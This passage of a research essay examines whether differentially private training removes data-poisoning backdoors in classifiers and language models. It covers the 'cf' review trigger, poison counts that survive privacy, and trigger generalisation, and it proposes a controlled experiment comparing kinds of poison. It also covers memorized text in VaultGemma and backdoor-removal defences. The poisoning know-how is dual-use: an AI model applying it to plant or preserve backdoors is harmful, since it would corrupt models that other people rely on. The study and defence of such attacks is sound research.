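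Experiments give the theory some support. Feldman cites work by Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot that measured how typical an image is by the strictest privacy guarantee under which a trained model still classifies it correctly. This measure agreed well with human judgments of typicality, and the images that private models got wrong were outliers or unusual members of their class. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to typical data sets.

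If Feldman is right, a model can generalize from an example it has memorized. For instance, it can memorize the only photograph of a rare bird and then recognize other birds of that species. In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, the part of each input that the network memorizes is random, but its statistical structure differs from class to class. Memorizing it therefore also helps with unusual new inputs, and DP-SGD makes more errors on those inputs than on the data as a whole. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

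But memorization of single examples cannot explain what happened to the 8s. Feldman proves that the average memorization score equals accuracy on the training examples minus accuracy on new ones, because an example is new to a model trained without it. The same reasoning applies within a class. The ordinary model got 97% of new 8s right, so the average score of the training 8s was at most about 0.03. Private training nevertheless lowered accuracy on new 8s by 20 points.

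A few memorized 8s are unlikely to have supported all of that accuracy. If they had, about a fifth of new 8s would each have depended on a single matching training image. With so many one-off styles in the training set, many other new 8s would have had no match, and the ordinary model could hardly have reached 97%. Clusters of two or three similar 8s are harder to rule out, since each member of a cluster can have a low score.

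### The 67 poisoned reviews

The same calculation applies to the 67 poisoned reviews in Waheed and colleagues' experiment. They taught an ordinary model a trigger, "cf", that worked on about 99% of new reviews, but they taught a private model almost nothing. If one poisoned review is left out of training, an ordinary model trained on the other 66 should give it the attacker's label almost as often as it does for any other new review containing "cf". The average memorization score of the 67 is then only about 0.01, assuming that 66 poisons work nearly as well as 67 and that the poisoned reviews resemble the test reviews.

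By Feldman's measure, the ordinary model had not memorized the poisoned reviews individually. It had learned a rule, in the sense that "cf" determined its answer on reviews it had never seen. Private training still removed the rule, with little loss of accuracy at ε = 8. So even when private training removes a poison and leaves accuracy mostly intact, this does not show that the poison was an exception rather than a rule.

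Waheed and colleagues call the 67 reviews "outliers", which fairly describes the data, since the reviews carry a strange token and often a wrong label. That doesn't show that the model stored them as outliers. Privacy also may not be the only reason the poison was removed, and only a non-private run with the same batches and updates would show how much it contributed.

Private training is therefore likely to remove a pattern with a few dozen examples whether the pattern is an exception or a rule, so removal is weak evidence of either. The 50 8s, the rare facts, and the friendly fire that Oprea and Jagielski measured on unpoisoned data all support this conclusion.

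Removal should be more informative when the poison has many examples. Du and colleagues' backdoor is a good case because their experiment closely resembles the one with the 8s. Both used small networks trained on MNIST for 60 passes, and both included training with a clipping norm of 1 and no noise. Clipping left accuracy on 8s at 93% with 500 examples of the digit, but it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.3% with 3,000 poisoned examples. Even if the backdoor is ten separate attacks with about 300 examples each, a difference this large is hard to explain by rarity alone.

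### Could the rule have been an exception clause?

Unlike the 8s, the backdoor has to override something. An 8 doesn't look much like any other digit, so few clean images conflict with learning it, but a marked 3 labeled "4" looks almost exactly like thousands of 3s labeled "3". Someone defending the inference could therefore say that the network stores a trigger as an exception to the rule of judging a digit by its shape. On this view, private training would remove the exception because it conflicts with the rule, and not merely because it has few examples.

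This fits Manoj and Blum's description of a backdoor as a second classifier inside the first, and it would explain why the marked digits were much more fragile than the 8s. But the marked digits also followed an unusually complicated rule, with a different wrong label for each digit, which might explain their fragility just as well.

Comparing two matched poisons could show whether private training removes a trigger because it conflicts with the main rule or because it is rare. In one version, 67 clearly negative reviews would contain "cf" and be labeled "positive". In the other, 67 texts that express no opinion would contain "cf" and have the same label, so the trigger would determine the answer without contradicting anything. If private training removed the first trigger but left the second in place, conflict with the main rule would matter, as the exception-clause account predicts. If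 both disappeared at about the same poison count, rarity would be the better explanation.

Another experiment could apply Feldman and Zhang's method of estimating influence to poisons, to test whether the clause is one link or a list of stored cases. It would suggest stored cases if the model's prediction for a new review with the trigger depended mainly on the few poisoned reviews most like it, and one link if the prediction depended on all of them about equally. The experiment would need between 6 and 67 poisons, because at 67 the trigger works so well that removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

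Finding the backdoor in a small, separate part of the network would be weaker evidence of memorization, because a simple rule about one token could also fit in a small part of a network. If disabling a few parameters stopped the trigger from working without changing the model's outputs on ordinary reviews, that would show that the backdoor is separable, but not that it was memorized.

Private training also removed the backdoor from Xu and colleagues' simplest text classifier, which had little capacity to store whole texts. This is some evidence that the backdoor did not depend on storing the poisoned texts one by one.

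Even good evidence that the model learned an exception clause would not fully support the inference that it memorized the poison. In the spelling rule "i before e, except after c", the exception is itself a rule, since a writer can apply it to new words. A clause about "cf" would likewise apply to new reviews. Calling it memorized would mean only that the model had learned a narrow rule that conflicts with a broader one, not that it had stored the poisoned reviews.

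## If a poison survives private training, has the model learned a rule?

With 3,367 poisoned reviews, the trigger "cf" worked almost as well after private training as after ordinary training. Waheed and colleagues explain that the poisoned records share a gradient direction, and that limiting each record's influence does not restrict this shared direction. However, a poison can survive private training without teaching the model a general rule. For example, an attacker could plant many copies of one mislabelled example, which would also share a gradient direction.

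### One record and the whole group

Feldman's memorization score compares training with and without one record. A group's influence is the difference between training with and without all of its records. Let g(k) be the attack success rate with k poisoned records in the training set. In the notation of Khaddaj and colleagues, s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k) is the gain from one more record, so the influence of the whole group is the sum of these gains:

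g(k) − g(0) = s(0) + s(1) + … + s(k − 1)

Leaving out a single record measures only the last term, s(k − 1). Once the success rate has levelled off, that term is close to zero, even if the sum is large.

The results from Waheed and colleagues give the average gain from each additional record, in percentage points of attack success.

| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 |
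|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 67 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| From 67 to 673 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| From 673 to 3,367 | Under 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Under private training, the average gain per record stayed below a tenth of a point, but the attacker had enough records for these small gains to add up.

Estimating a group's influence without retraining is risky. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested a common shortcut that assumes the model changes only slightly when training points are removed. The shortcut's estimates for large groups correlated well with the true effects on real data sets, but the errors were sometimes large, and the correlation need not hold in general. For a backdoor that has levelled off, the influences of single records would add up to almost nothing. Retraining without the whole group is safer.

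Suppose an attacker plants 300 copies of one dog photograph, all labelled "fish". If one copy is removed, the model still learns the label from the other 299, so each copy has a memorization score near zero. If all 300 are removed, the model labels the photograph "dog". The scores look just like those of a trigger backdoor, but the model has learned only an exception, the label of one photograph.

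With enough copies, this exception should survive private training, much as targeted attacks with several poisons did at moderate settings. Survival under a strict privacy budget therefore shows that the records had a combined effect, but not that the model learned anything from them about other inputs.

### Repeated text in VaultGemma

The same problem arises in Google's account of VaultGemma, its privately trained language model. The model's privacy guarantee protects each training sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2. Google says in its announcement that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide the information if many sequences contain it.

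The claim about single sequences is somewhat stronger than the guarantee. At ε = 2, one sequence can multiply the probability of an answer by up to 7.4. If a model trained without the sequence would answer a question correctly 20% of the time, a model trained with it could do so up to 89% of the time. The guarantee is much more effective for long, unpredictable passages, because the probability of guessing 50 such tokens is practically zero even after multiplying it by 7.4.

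Google tested VaultGemma for memorization on passages sampled evenly from its training sources, and the model reproduced none of them. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that most passages in such a sample probably occur only once, and that language models rarely reproduce text they have seen once. They instead tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and whose first 50 tokens are always followed by the same text there.

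| Model | Passages continued exactly |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% |

VaultGemma reproduced fewer passages than the non-private models, but it still reproduced many. In one example, it completed a SHA-1 hash, which has no pattern that a model could learn from other strings. This exception survived private training at a strict privacy budget.

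Diwan and colleagues could not inspect VaultGemma's training data, so nobody outside Google knows how often it contained these passages. According to the technical report on *VaultGemma*, the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Seven copies are too few to explain the result. With VaultGemma's δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, group privacy limits the chance of reproducing an unguessable passage to about 0.002% for seven copies, 6% for 11 and 46% for 12. Many of the reproduced passages must therefore have appeared in numerous documents or been partly guessable from similar text.

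Google's statement about facts in many sequences covers two cases. A thousand sequences might repeat the same sentence giving a company's founding date, or each might word the fact differently. The fact could survive private training in both cases, but the varied sentences would probably help the model more when a question is worded in a new way.

### How far does the learned pattern reach?

Part of the disagreement is over the word "memorization". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, describe text backdoors as "element-wise memorization", meaning that the model memorizes an element shared by many texts (a word, phrase, sentence structure or style) and not the texts themselves. They count learning a rule, in the sense used here, as memorization. In their definition, a model has memorized a trigger with strength β if adding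 it to any text that lacks it, and that does not already have the attacker's label, produces that label with probability at least β.

Testing a model on inputs it has not seen shows whether it has learned a rule. Waheed and colleagues tested the backdoor on 872 reviews that they had kept out of training, so the backdoor that survived with 3,367 poisons was a rule. These tests are more direct evidence of a rule than survival is. Thousands of copies of one poisoned review with no trigger would have little effect on the model's output for most other reviews.

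Success on new inputs does not show which feature the model uses, so another test is to alter the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (2024) did this under ordinary training. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, a patch learned in the top left corner also worked in the top right corner, but not in either bottom corner. Researchers often flip training images left to right at random, which would produce this pattern but would not explain why it disappeared on CIFAR-100. Two other triggers, a faint second picture and a regular signal, covered the whole image. Stronger versions usually worked, while weaker ones were less reliable.

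Altered triggers generally worked better when more of the training data was poisoned. The number of poisons may therefore affect both whether the model learns a rule and how broad that rule is. Two models could respond equally often to "cf" but differently to "CF" or "cg". A model that ignores "cg" may still have learned a narrow rule.

Whether a backdoor works can also depend on the type of input that carries the trigger. The attack in *BadLingual* (2025) uses a whole language, such as French or German, as the trigger. With too many training steps, the backdoor became less effective on other tasks, apparently because the model had started relying on other features of its training examples as well. This may have begun before 500 steps for French, but only after 2,000 for German and Italian. A comparable test of the review backdoor would be to insert "cf" into product complaints or news reports.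 If the trigger worked only in film reviews, the model would have learned a rule that applies only to film reviews containing "cf".

### A score for regular and exceptional examples

These tests examine how far the finished model's behavior extends. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead scores the training examples, which it compares to English past tenses. Most verbs add "-ed", while a learner has to memorize that "go" becomes "went". In between are groups such as "sing" and "sang", "ring" and "rang", which break the main rule but follow a pattern of their own. A trigger backdoor looks most like one of these groups.

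For an input x with label y, the consistency profile is

C(n) = average of Pr(a model trained on D without (x, y) gives x the label y)

where the average is over random training sets D of size n. The consistency score is the average of C(n) over different sizes. It is high when a model can work out the label from a few other examples, and low when even a large training set does not help. Feldman's score, by contrast, uses training sets of a single size.

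An exact calculation for CIFAR-10 would require more than two trillion models. Jiang and colleagues instead trained 2,000 models at each of nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and used each model to score all the images it had not seen. The lowest-scoring images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. Models sometimes did worse than chance on them even with 90% of the data, because the regular examples led them to predict a different label. Jiang and colleagues compare this with children who say "goed" after learning the "-ed" rule.

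Jiang and colleagues applied the score to ordinary and randomly mislabelled images, not to triggers, but it could separate a trigger from a repeated exception. Of the 67 poisoned reviews that contain "cf", a random 10% of the data would include about seven, enough for the trigger to work perhaps a fifth of the time. A random 90% would include about 60, and the trigger would work almost every time. The profile for any one of these reviews would therefore rise steeply.

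For a copied exception, the profile should stay near zero at every size if the researcher leaves out all the copies together. Leaving out only one would make the exception look regular, because the model could learn its label from the remaining copies. An attacker could also plant many slightly altered versions of the same review, so the researcher would have to leave out near-copies too.

### Which examples does a network learn first?

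Measuring how quickly the network learns an example takes less compute. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that a network should learn consistent examples early because their gradients point in similar directions. On CIFAR-10, the network's confidence in an example's label, averaged over training so far, had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score. When they gave random labels to 25% of the images, over 95% of the slowest-learned quarter had random labels.

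In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell faster with stronger attacks and higher poison shares. If the network had stored the trigger examples one by one, it should have learned them slowly, like the randomly labelled images discussed earlier.

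Li and colleagues turned this into a defence. It picks out the 1% of training examples with the lowest loss early in training, then trains the model to stop predicting those examples' labels. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7% with no loss of accuracy. Unlearning 1% of the data could disable a backdoor taught by 10% of it, which suggests that the poisoned examples depended on a common link.

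Later work mostly agrees. *DLP* (2024) reports that networks fit poisoned images before clean ones, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes several newer defences that build on the same observation. *BackdoorBench* found that networks learned poisoned examples faster in most cases and rarely forgot them. The exception was a small patch, for which the loss on patched training images did not fall below the loss on clean ones, although the trigger worked very well on test images. *BackdoorBench* suggests that random cropping during training may have cut the patch out of some images.

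Language models can instead learn the main task first and the trigger later, as Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) found with the pre-trained model RoBERTa in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. Limiting RoBERTa's training usually removed the backdoor. On the film reviews that Waheed and colleagues used, one way of restricting the trainable parameters reduced the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell by less than a point. Making fewer passes through the data or lowering the learning rate usually worked too.

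The results are compatible if learning order depends on how hard each task is for that model. An image network trained from scratch has to learn what cats and ships look like, so a fixed patch is easier to learn. A pre-trained language model has already learned a lot about positive and negative words, but nothing about "cf". So if a model learns the poisons late, that is not good evidence that it stored them separately.

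Early learning is also an unreliable sign that a network has learned a rule. Copies of one mislabelled image have identical gradients, so a network should learn them quickly even though they teach no rule. Both learning speed and survival under private training depend on how much the records' gradients reinforce one another.

### An experiment with three kinds of poison

A controlled experiment, for example on film reviews, could separate reinforcement from generality by planting the same number of records in each of three ways.

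| Poison | Planted records | Alignment of gradients | Test on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated exceptions | k different negative reviews labelled "positive" | Weak | Reviews with similar wording |
| Copied exception | One of those reviews, k times | Perfect | Paraphrases of that review |
| Trigger | The k different reviews, each with "cf" added | Partial | New reviews with "cf", altered triggers, other kinds of text |

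The unrelated exceptions and the trigger examples would differ only in the added token. Researchers would repeat the copied exception with several different reviews, because some are easier to mislabel than others. They would train each of the three kinds of poison in four ways: with neither clipping nor noise, with clipping alone, with noise alone, and with both. Testing six poison counts with five repetitions each would require 360 training runs, plus runs without poison. This seems feasible, since *SilentCall* reports 161 runs for a single kind of backdoor.

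For all three poisons, the main measurement should be how often the model gives the planted reviews their planted label, minus how often models trained the same way without any of the planted records do so. This difference is the influence of the whole group of planted records. Tests on other inputs would then show how far the effect extends beyond the planted reviews. Thousands of negative reviews labelled "positive" might also make the model more likely to label any review positive, so researchers would need to check ordinary negative reviews.

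Matching the models' accuracy on clean reviews is harder. Stopping ordinary training early would match the accuracy of a private model, but would also give the network fewer updates in which to learn the poison. It would be better to fix the batches and the number of updates, then choose a learning rate for each method so that all four reach about the same accuracy. This would weaken the ordinary model, so the experiment should also include one at full strength. Without these controls, researchers might attribute to privacy an effect that Zhu and colleagues produced just by lowering the learning rate.

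Plain SGD would be the best optimizer for the main runs. Jiang and colleagues found that Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, reduced the difference in learning speed between regular and irregular examples. Adaptive steps also make the effect of clipping harder to see.

Several studies have already run parts of this experiment.

| Study | Poison | Training methods | Poison counts |
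|---|---|---|---|
| Waheed and colleagues | Trigger | Ordinary; clipping with noise | 6 to 3,367 |
| Xu and colleagues | Trigger | All four | One for each data set |
| Noor and colleagues | Copied secrets | Ordinary; clipping; clipping with noise | 1 to 50 copies |
| Hong and colleagues | Assorted mislabelled images; copies of three images | Ordinary; clipping | 4,320 |

Hong and colleagues come closest to comparing different kinds of poison on the same data, but they did not include a trigger in that comparison, and they measured the loss of overall accuracy rather than whether the model learned the planted labels. The other studies used different models and tasks, so their poison counts cannot be compared to determine whether a trigger needs more records than a copied exception.

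If reinforcement alone decides survival, the unrelated exceptions should disappear under private training, while the copied exception and the trigger should both reappear as the number of records rises. The trigger would probably need more records because its gradients align less well. Survival would then not show whether the model had learned a rule.

The trigger might instead survive at counts where the copied exception disappears, possibly because clean reviews with similar wording push the model back toward the correct label for the copied review, while almost none of them contain "cf". Its survival at those counts would then be some evidence that the model learned a rule. If the unrelated exceptions also survived, the clipping and noise would be too weak to suppress single records. The experiment would then need stricter settings before the trigger's survival could show even that the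 poisoned records had acted together.
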